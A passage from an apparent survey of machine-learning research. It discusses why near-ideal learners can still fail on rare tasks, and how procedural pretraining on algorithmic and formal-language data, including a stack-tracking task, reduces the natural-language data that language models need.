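With K = 30 and η = 0.001, the first term is 30 and the second is about a million. But the extra error, averaged over tasks drawn from the prior, is only of order η. So a model can be very close to ideal on average and still fail badly on a rare task. This may explain why a small transformer failed on extremely rare sine-wave frequencies that an ideal learner would have handled. Li and Teng's theory supports adding synthetic examples of important but rare tasks, as the designers of tabular priors do.

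*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical chapter on the theory, applies the no-free-lunch argument to this approach too. Even a predictor that considers every program depends on how it weights them.

### Artificial data before text

Training on artificial tasks can prepare language models for text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that first trained on data from simple algorithms and formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). This data made up 0.1–0.3% of the total. The models then reached the same loss as normally trained ones with 55% of the usual data for natural language, 67% for code and 86% for informal mathematics.

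*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) uses a task of this kind based on a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. The model reads 128 tokens of input and must then list what is left on the stack, from top to bottom. This requires the model to keep track of changes and recall earlier items, but teaches it no facts or vocabulary.

The savings in text show that practice on abstract operations can transfer to very different material. But a lower loss on text can have many causes, so it doesn't show that the models can learn more kinds of task from a prompt. The warm-up may also work by giving the network a better starting point, which would make its effect similar to that of an architectural bias. Arda and colleagues saw such an effect when they changed only the initial weights.
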